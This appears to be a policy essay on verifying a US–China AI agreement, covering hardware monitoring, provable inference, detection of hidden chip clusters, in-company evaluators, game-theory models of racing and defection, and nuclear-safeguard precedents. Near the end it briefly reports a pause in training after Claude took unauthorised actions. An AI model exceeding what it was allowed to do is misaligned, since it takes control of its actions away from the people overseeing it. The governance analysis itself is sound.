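Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted cluster "a tall order", since each country would worry that the other had hidden a way to copy what was put into it. Baker and colleagues list further problems. The same calculation can give slightly different results when repeated, so the comparison needs some tolerance. An operator might also write code and data designed to pass the test. Even a genuine match proves only that the declared work took place, so inspectors need another way to find out whether the chips did anything else.

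### Devices, proofs and inspectors

In November 2026, researchers from China and Western countries published a joint study of the available options. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The main methods fit under those names roughly as follows:

| Approach | Main methods | Readiness | What protects secrets |
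|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors, cameras, interviews, evaluators inside companies | Usable now if the host grants access | Limits on what visitors see, take away and publish |
| Proof | Repeating a sample of the work, cryptographic proofs | Prototypes and partial designs | The checker sees a result without the model or data behind it |
| Infrastructure | Security features in chips, devices that monitor traffic or power | Mostly needs years of development and testing | Sealed equipment releases only the agreed information |

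Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, three technical and three based on people. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat who got past one would still have to get past the others.

Security features inside a chip could record what it does. This would give the clearest view and, eventually, the smallest margin of error. But inspectors would have to trust a chip that their rival's companies might have designed, and owners might have to replace chips that weren't secure enough.

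A *network tap* is a separate device that copies the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Both countries could examine the device before it was installed. Some versions would fit existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping the taps apart from the place where inspectors analyse the evidence. The taps would commit the operator to a record, and a computer in a sealed room without outside connections would check random samples of it. The record could show each time a model processed data, and on which chip.

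Sensors can also measure a data centre's power use, which inspectors can use to estimate how much computing it did. If the declared work accounts for much less than the estimate, some computing was not declared. Power readings expose little about a model, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the readings alone could identify training if a government was trying to disguise it.

None of this equipment is yet reliable against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expected in July 2025 that a cheater could probably evade all three technical layers until research had progressed substantially. Scher and Thiergart had estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one promising device, a sealed processor attached to an AI chip, in less than two years. At the end of 2026, Shih and colleagues wrote that the methods varied in maturity and that finding practical ones would still take more research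 and testing.

One exception may be restricting the connections between chips instead of analysing what passes through them. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Engineers could probably build this with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

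The protection depends on the threshold, though. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a single group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about seven and a half months for 10²⁴. With a threshold of 10²⁴, the groups would have to be much smaller, which would make it harder to run large models for customers.

### Proving something without showing it

Cryptography offers another way round the secrecy problem. In Lawfare's example, one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows a second party the result, along with evidence that it used the right program and data. The second party can verify this without seeing the data.

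In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve that does this for a language model's answers. Its developers first publish a commitment to one set of weights, and FlashProve then proves mathematically that those weights generated a given reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. For example, a company under Amodei's proposed waiting period might prove that its researchers were using an approved older model.

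Producing the proofs takes a lot of computing. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the system used about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. But checking a proof of about a thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process, took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. If an operator committed to all its answers first and then proved one in every thousand, chosen at random, the proofs would add about 7 per cent to the computing.

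That would be affordable, but FlashProve can't enforce a limit on training by itself. It proves which model gave an answer, but not how much computing was used to train the model or what the other chips in the building were doing. Its developers also don't guarantee that their paper, their formally checked protocol and the running code match in every detail. A government that depended on it would want its own engineers to check that they do, which the public release allows.

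### Chips nobody has declared

Everything so far concerns chips that inspectors know about. If they could track all new chips, they would need to search for undeclared ones only at the start of an agreement, because no more could disappear later. But that search may be the hardest part of the scheme.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups methods by how much help they need from the suspected country. Satellite imaging needs little or no help, so another country can use it without the suspected country's agreement. Analysts look mainly for cooling equipment in the images. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs a large water-cooled plant, which stands out. One with 1,000 can use air cooling that looks much more ordinary, and one with 100 can fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling outside.

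More innocent buildings also resemble the target as it gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records have the same weakness, since millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as 100 chips. Inspectors could look closely at a thousand large sites, but not at every warehouse, factory and office that uses a few hundred kilowatts.

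These figures are for buildings that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. They also warn that their estimate of what satellites can find relies on a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites, or may know how to hide larger ones.

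A developer could also spread a run over many small sites, none of which stands out. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for suspicious buildings. They also propose monitoring fairly small data centres and limiting the connections between groups of chips. These measures work only on chips inspectors have already found, so they can't replace a good inventory.

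Better hardware will make the search harder, because a training run fits in a smaller building when chips do more work for the same power. Algorithmic progress has the same effect.

### People who might report a violation

A secret project also needs people. Baker and colleagues' other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. None requires new technology, and all three could reveal almost any kind of violation, from a missing shipment of chips to a false test result.

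Whether whistleblowers expose a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, a project with 200 people would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure, and one with 20 people would have an 18 per cent chance. Real staff wouldn't decide independently. A government would choose people it trusted and could threaten their families, but one person's report might encourage others to speak.

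This method also weakens as the threshold falls, because a smaller cluster needs fewer engineers, suppliers and guards. It would probably work best for a project that had to recruit from companies and universities, and worst for a military programme whose members already expected to keep secrets.

An agreement could protect confidential information by letting staff report only certain violations, and only to a private channel. Protecting the staff is harder, particularly from their own government. Interviewers could look for inconsistencies between the accounts of different employees, but people can lie, and Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse better lie detectors. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without permission, but they may be unable to show it without revealing how they got it, in which case other countries would have to take their word for it.

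### Watching capability from inside a company

Even a perfect record of every chip wouldn't show what a model can do. To check a capability threshold, someone has to test the models or study the work inside the company, preferably before a release. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the evaluator that developed the time-horizon measure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team workspace, equipment and internal tools. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

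From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so an inspector who had only counted chips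 would have missed the change.

METR also differed from Anthropic on whether the company's models had crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, and that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

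This is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can learn things that a company's public reports leave out. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its conclusions. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It wrote that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

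Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Publishing a method that speeds up AI development would defeat the purpose of pacing it. But negotiators also need to measure algorithmic progress to decide how quickly a compute threshold should fall.

Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic ended this check before METR reached a conclusion. The evaluators did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment, but it noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict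 reviewed their work.

A treaty could improve on some of this by giving evaluators a legal right to information and letting them report privately to governments. But between rivals, this would give Chinese officials the details that Anthropic withheld because they could help a competitor, and give American officials the same kind of details about Chinese companies.

The evaluators could instead come from both countries and pass on only a few agreed conclusions, such as whether a model had crossed the threshold. Each government would then depend on its own citizens to judge evidence it couldn't see. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in a sealed part of the chip, where both sides approve the code and neither sees the other's secrets. They doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Even on a secure chip, a poor test would give unreliable results.

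### What a pilot between rivals would have to show

The two governments could start testing these methods before they agree on a limit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority and precedents that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. *Verification for International AI Governance* outlines a workable scheme whose two main parts are special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, where private calculations can be run. The governments could build small versions of both in a pilot. American and Chinese engineers could begin with a model that anyone can download, as FlashProve's developers did, so that an early mistake wouldn't expose a company's best work.

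Governments would first have to decide what to verify. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims they could check, such as that a data centre runs only a model that has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo, which builds verification tools, wants governments and companies to choose their priorities soon because some of its tools can verify only one kind of claim.

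The system would then have to catch violations that a cluster's operators had tried to hide. Each side could secretly add forbidden work to a declared cluster and see whether the other detected it. Some of these tests should use about 0.3 per cent of the cluster's capacity, the share of a 100,000-chip site that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need over 90 days. A system that detected only much larger violations might support a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP but not one of 10²⁴.

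Monitoring would also need to produce very few false alarms. If inspectors made 930 checks at each site every 90 days and one honest record in a thousand failed by accident, they would wrongly accuse each innocent site about once every three months. With hundreds of sites, real violations would be lost among the false alarms unless a second test could quickly tell them apart. Inspectors would need to complete that test while a 90-day run was still under way, which leaves diplomats little time to negotiate access.

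Each government would also have to let the other's experts attack its equipment. The host could plant harmless secrets in the cluster and see whether the visitors extract them. Both sides would need to open randomly chosen devices and compare the circuits with the agreed design. Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an unsolved problem, so solving it would be useful even if the two countries never signed an agreement.

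The hardest test would be finding chips outside the declared data centres. Each country could set up harmless clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 chips at undisclosed sites on its own territory, and let the other search for them with satellites, electricity data and any other methods it was willing to use. Finding nearly all the 1,000-chip clusters would suggest that the 10-megawatt limit on satellite detection matters less than public research implies. If the searchers kept missing them, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to rely on an almost complete inventory of chips and on people willing to report hidden clusters.

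## Whether the parties gain more by complying or defecting

Monitoring can show a government whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but the rival's desire to keep it depends on what it could gain from *defection* (breaking the agreement, openly or in secret).

### One race, two games

Suppose that the United States and China each choose between holding back and racing. In the tables below, a higher number means a better outcome, and each pair gives the American payoff first. In this table, both governments think the prize is fairly safe to win:

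| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| US races | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

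Now suppose both governments think the prize could easily destroy whoever wins it. Only the payoff for racing alone changes, from 5 to 3:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now does best if both hold back, but a government that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too. This is a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

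If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *q*, then in the stag hunt:

holding back is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*

racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Let *q* be the probability the United States assigns to the other side holding back. If each side prefers to hold back when the other does, holding back is better once *q* is above one half, so monitoring that gives each side reasonable confidence in the other may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 2 + 3*q* and holding back is worth 1 + 3*q*, so racing is better however confident the United States is. Monitoring then works only if violations are penalized.

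Which game the parties are playing depends on how dangerous they think the AI is. Suppose that racing alone is worth 6 if the AI turns out to be safe and 0 if it causes a catastrophe. At a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth about 5, and at 50 per cent it is worth 3. The game changes at one in three, where racing alone is worth 4. If a safe victory were worth 10, the game would change only at 60 per cent, so a government that hopes to dominate the world would have to see a higher risk of catastrophe before the game changed.

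Complying is in both governments' interest only if both are frightened of advanced AI. If Washington puts the danger at 50 per cent and Beijing at 10, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington will race because it expects this. Karnofsky doubts that most people pushing AI forward share the fear. If he is right, the real race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

### Disputes about which game it is

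*Against racing to AGI* uses a similar table to show that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing brings greater dangers and smaller benefits than its supporters think, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If that last claim is right, the United States will rarely be able to race alone, and so will rarely get the payoff of 5 in the first table.

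Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that often motivate a race: superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and put survival first. They argue that on these assumptions a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma" (a stag hunt) and that cooperation is achievable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

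This is a good answer to someone who holds both assumptions and thinks control could easily fail. But a government can believe superintelligence would be decisive and still trust its own engineers to control it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model of a race, the fear of coming second can cancel the value of waiting, and the players then race however large the catastrophe would be. Investors, by contrast, usually wait longer when a mistake would cost more.

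If a government is certain that its rival will deploy a risky system, it faces the same catastrophe whether or not it goes first. Its choice then depends only on the advantage of being first, not on the size of the catastrophe. An agreement can change this by making the government less certain. If there is an even chance that the rival will hold back, deploying has an even chance of creating a danger that nobody would otherwise have faced.

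### How much safety a race costs

Parties also choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice with five assumptions:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
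4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures *enmity*. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They then looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

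Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning on those terms is worth about *s* − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore gains by overtaking if:

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > Δ ÷ *e*

To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety level no higher than its lead divided by enmity (Δ ÷ *e*). With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

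The formulas in the paper give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1, which means that dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
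| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger here, with one exception. Having more teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change who wins. A team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a stronger reason to take risks. But more information doesn't always increase the danger. With two teams and low enmity between them, the danger is lower when each knows both teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own.

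The percentages depend on arbitrary scales, so only their direction matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts every team equally. If a disaster mainly hurt the team that caused it, a careful rival could let that team go first and survive its mistake.

### What monitors should keep to themselves

The model is a reason to handle inspectors' findings carefully. A report that a Chinese company is only a month behind could lead an American company to cut a month of testing. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before might also make a rival hurry.

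But Armstrong and colleagues' model covers only what teams know about each other's capability. Inspectors under an agreement would mainly report whether each party was keeping to the limit, and a party that knows its rivals are being careful has less reason to cut corners itself. The teams in the model can't make binding agreements, so the results don't count against monitoring as such. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of a dangerous equilibrium, and they warn that secrecy can make it hard to build the trust that agreements need.

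The model therefore adds a reason for inspectors to report only whether each side has complied, not how capable its AI systems are. This is easier with a compute threshold than with a capability threshold, because testers have to find out what a system can do before they can say whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Even if they reported only that it had crossed, a rival would learn something about the system's capabilities.

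### When complying pays

Consider a party whose rivals are all complying. Let *G* be what it would gain from a violation that nobody detected, *L* what it would lose if the others detected it and responded in time, and *p* the probability that they do. Both *G* and *L* are measured against what the party gets by complying. Then:

expected gain from cheating = (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

Complying pays when this is below zero:

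*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a secret violator gets 5 instead of 4, so *G* is 1. If the only punishment is that the other side starts racing again, both fall to 2, so *L* is 2. Complying is the better choice if *p* is above one third, which fairly weak monitoring might achieve. If racing alone were worth 100, *G* would be 96 and *p* would have to be above about 98 per cent.

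| Gain if undetected (*G*) | Loss if detected (*L*) | Probability of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 96 | 2 | 98% |

The more a party fears the technology, the lower *p* needs to be. If a safe victory is worth 6 and the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, racing alone is worth 4.5, so *G* is only 0.5 and *p* has to be above 20 per cent. Once the chance of catastrophe passes one third, *G* is negative and the party would comply even without monitoring. Research that convinced both governments of the danger could therefore increase compliance as much as better sensors would, though research that convinced them they could control superintelligence might reduce it.

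False alarms raise the probability needed, because a party that expects punishment anyway has less reason to behave. If inspectors wrongly accuse a complying party with probability *f*, and it suffers the full penalty, the condition becomes:

*p* > (*G* + *f* × *L*) ÷ (*G* + *L*)

With equal gains and losses, a 10 per cent chance of a false conviction raises the requirement from 50 to 55 per cent.

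A government decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of *p*, the probability of detection, and that estimate may be wrong. If its intelligence service is overconfident about hiding violations, the government may cheat even though it will probably be caught. Public trials in which inspectors find hidden computing clusters would help by showing governments how good the inspectors are.

### When detection comes too late

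The condition assumes that the other parties can take away the violator's gain. They can't if the violator finishes first, so detection helps only if it leaves them enough time to respond.

Suppose that the others have a 10 per cent chance each month of detecting a secret project, and need three months to agree on the evidence and stop it. If the breakout time is 12 months, they have to detect the project within the first nine:

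useful probability of detection = 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61 per cent

| Breakout time | Months in which detection is early enough | Useful probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 | 61% |
| 6 months | 3 | 27% |
| 4 months | 1 | 10% |
| 3 months or less | 0 | 0% |

If *G* and *L* are equal, a party gains more by complying only in the first row. In the last row, even if inspectors noticed the project on its first day, the violator would still keep the gain and might by then be too powerful to punish.

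MIRI describes how an agreement could collapse. A state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it may "dash for the finish line". Others would probably try to sabotage the project, but those with their own chips might doubt that sabotage would work and join the race instead. The chance of collapse therefore depends on how long states believe a defector would need to reach superintelligence (the breakout time), and AI that speeds up AI research shortens that time.

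A faster response would help. MIRI's draft allows about a week for questions and a first inspection, though the host could still dispute the result. A lower threshold would also help, because a violator would have further to go from the first forbidden step to a dangerous system, but smaller projects are harder to find. If a lower threshold halved the monthly chance of detection to 5 per cent but lengthened the breakout time from 4 months to 24, the chance of detecting a violation in time to respond would rise from 10 to 66 per cent. If the breakout time rose only to 5 months, that chance would stay at about 10 per cent.

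### Making cheating less attractive

Sanctions raise *L* only by the loss the violator expects from them. If sanctions would cost a country 10 and it sees a 30 per cent chance that others will impose them, *L* rises by 3. That chance is lower for the United States and China, which few countries could afford to boycott. The automatic trade penalties that Trager and colleagues propose are meant to raise that chance. The threat of sabotage also raises *L*.

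Some existing penalties are tiny. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published safety framework (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). If a company could make $100 million by releasing a model early, and the fine were its only worry, *p* would have to be above 99 per cent to deter it. Losing customers or being sued could cost it far more.

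Sharing benefits can both raise *L* and lower *G*. Suppose that *G* is 8 and *L* is 2, so the parties need an 80 per cent chance of detection. If members also get access to shared computing worth 3, which a violator would forfeit, *L* rises to 5 and the required chance falls to 62 per cent. If sharing also makes winning alone less valuable and cuts *G* to 5, the required chance falls to 50 per cent. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, sharing would lower enmity, because a team that gets part of the winner's gains has less to fear from losing.

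Scholefield and colleagues review several such incentives. A joint research project could attract scientists as well as states. Sharing AI technology would appeal most to countries far from the frontier, but might also suit a leading country that wants a larger share of the world market. They cite Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement. This finding supports a trade club, whose members trade freely with one another and restrict trade with everyone else. The finding is weaker evidence for an AI agreement, since few trade treaties have required a great power to give up something it thought might decide its survival.

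An incentive to join also has to cover the cost of membership. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring would cost them a lot relative to their economies, and suggests that richer members pay. It also proposes funding jobs in safer research for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive for a secret project to hire.

MIRI points out that a company in a country outside the agreement could make huge profits if it succeeded, but would not have to pay for the damage if it caused a catastrophe. Its owners may therefore see a prisoner's dilemma even if their government sees a stag hunt. A treaty that changes only a government's payoffs relies on that government to change its companies' payoffs through licences, liability or criminal law.

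### Promises without penalties

Companies have already tried a weak version of a shared threshold. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The list later grew to twenty. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. They were to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025.

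METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a frontier safety policy by December 2025. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the companies without a policy included all three Chinese signatories, but that the problem wasn't limited to Chinese companies.

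Publishing a document was the easiest promise to keep and to check. Anyone could see who had broken it, but nobody imposed a penalty. Earlier voluntary promises followed a similar pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI content and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can look for a watermark more easily than they can inspect a company's security.

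The published frameworks also leave companies a lot of freedom. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. But rivals deciding whether to trust one another would have to rely mainly on the written frameworks.

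### Clauses about rivals

Some frameworks let a company relax its standards if its competitors take more risk. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Version 2.0 had no such provision. Meta commits to stopping development if its protections fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment no longer applies once a competitor's model can do the same harm.

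In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. According to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* post, earlier versions of the policy had always included a warning that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

In a stag hunt, a promise to hold back only while others do is reasonable. But a company that judges its rivals' conduct for itself may be mistaken, or may believe what suits it. A standard tied to competitors' conduct can also weaken gradually. If each new release may be 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest model already on the market, ten releases can raise the risk 2.6-fold without anyone breaking a rule. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others. A monitored threshold would stop this drift by setting an absolute limit, and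 an outside body, rather than the company, would judge whether a rival had crossed it.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Companies sometimes pause work on their own. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on models after finding that its upcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

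These pauses are evidence against the bleakest view of the race, that nobody will ever stop first. They are weaker evidence about whether companies would comply with a shared threshold, because a company has its own reasons to fix a model that might attack its customers, while the dangers an agreement is meant to prevent fall mostly on other people.

Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next main training run by at least six weeks is a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

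The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that holding up Anthropic's training run delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. On that estimate, Anthropic holds up its run by about 17 days for each day the world gains. This looks like the worst outcome for a player in the prisoner's dilemma, who holds back while the other races, but Anthropic's research continues during the delay, which limits both its loss and everyone else's gain.

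If all the leading developers stopped research as well as training for six weeks, dangerous capabilities would probably arrive nearly six weeks later. Each developer would want to know that the others had stopped, but a halt in research is much harder to check than a postponed training run. Companies may therefore find it easiest to agree to postpone only training, which is the kind of delay that achieves the least.

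## What earlier agreements with monitored limits show

Nobody can measure how parties would behave under an AI agreement before one exists, but states have accepted limits on other dangerous things since the 1920s. The records show who cheated, how others found out and what they did about it. Nuclear safeguards, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Washington Naval Treaty each failed at least once, in different ways.

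### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may run reactors but not build weapons, so IAEA inspectors need to know how much missing material matters. They use a measure called the *significant quantity*. A text published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, defines it as roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

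*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the accounts that operators keep of their nuclear material. Inspectors take quick, rough measurements of many containers, which would reveal a large theft from a few of them, and more sensitive measurements of a random sample, which would reveal small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection. Inspectors usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

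The threshold itself may be wrong. Researchers from the Natural Resources Defense Council, writing for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, argue that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times lower, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kg. The agency has kept its uranium figure for more than four decades. It already appeared in the agency's first glossary in 1980, according to a passage quoted by Moore (2025) in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

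A plutonium threshold that is eight times too high does not become less accurate over time. But algorithms are improving threefold a year, so a FLOP threshold that was right on the day of signing would be eight times too high in under two years.

Even so, Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under full safeguards in about 50 years of inspections across dozens of countries. States that wanted a bomb used other facilities instead. This is good evidence that regular inspection deters cheating at declared sites, even with a flawed threshold.

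### Iraq's undeclared sites

Iraq was a member of the treaty and accepted inspections, but these covered only what it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that it had come close to building a bomb in secret facilities. According to Baker, experts think the negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement without the IAEA noticing.

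Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it has to report much more, including factories that make enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can also visit undeclared locations and take samples, with some restrictions. They still rely heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look.

Baker knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret nuclear fuel plant while under the protocol. The protocol may have deterred states from trying, or few of the states that accepted it may have wanted a bomb. It helped inspectors find man-made uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran. But many states never adopted it, and the agency's evaluations are slow. In 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

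Most AI proposals focus more on declared chips than on hidden ones, and Iraq's programme shows the risk of doing so. It took a war to expose the gap in monitoring and another six years to agree on a remedy.

### Caught but not stopped

Inspectors began work in North Korea in 1992 and soon found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. After years of negotiation, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, but North Korea still has the weapons. Other governments had 14 years between the first warning and the first test, so more time to respond would not necessarily have helped.

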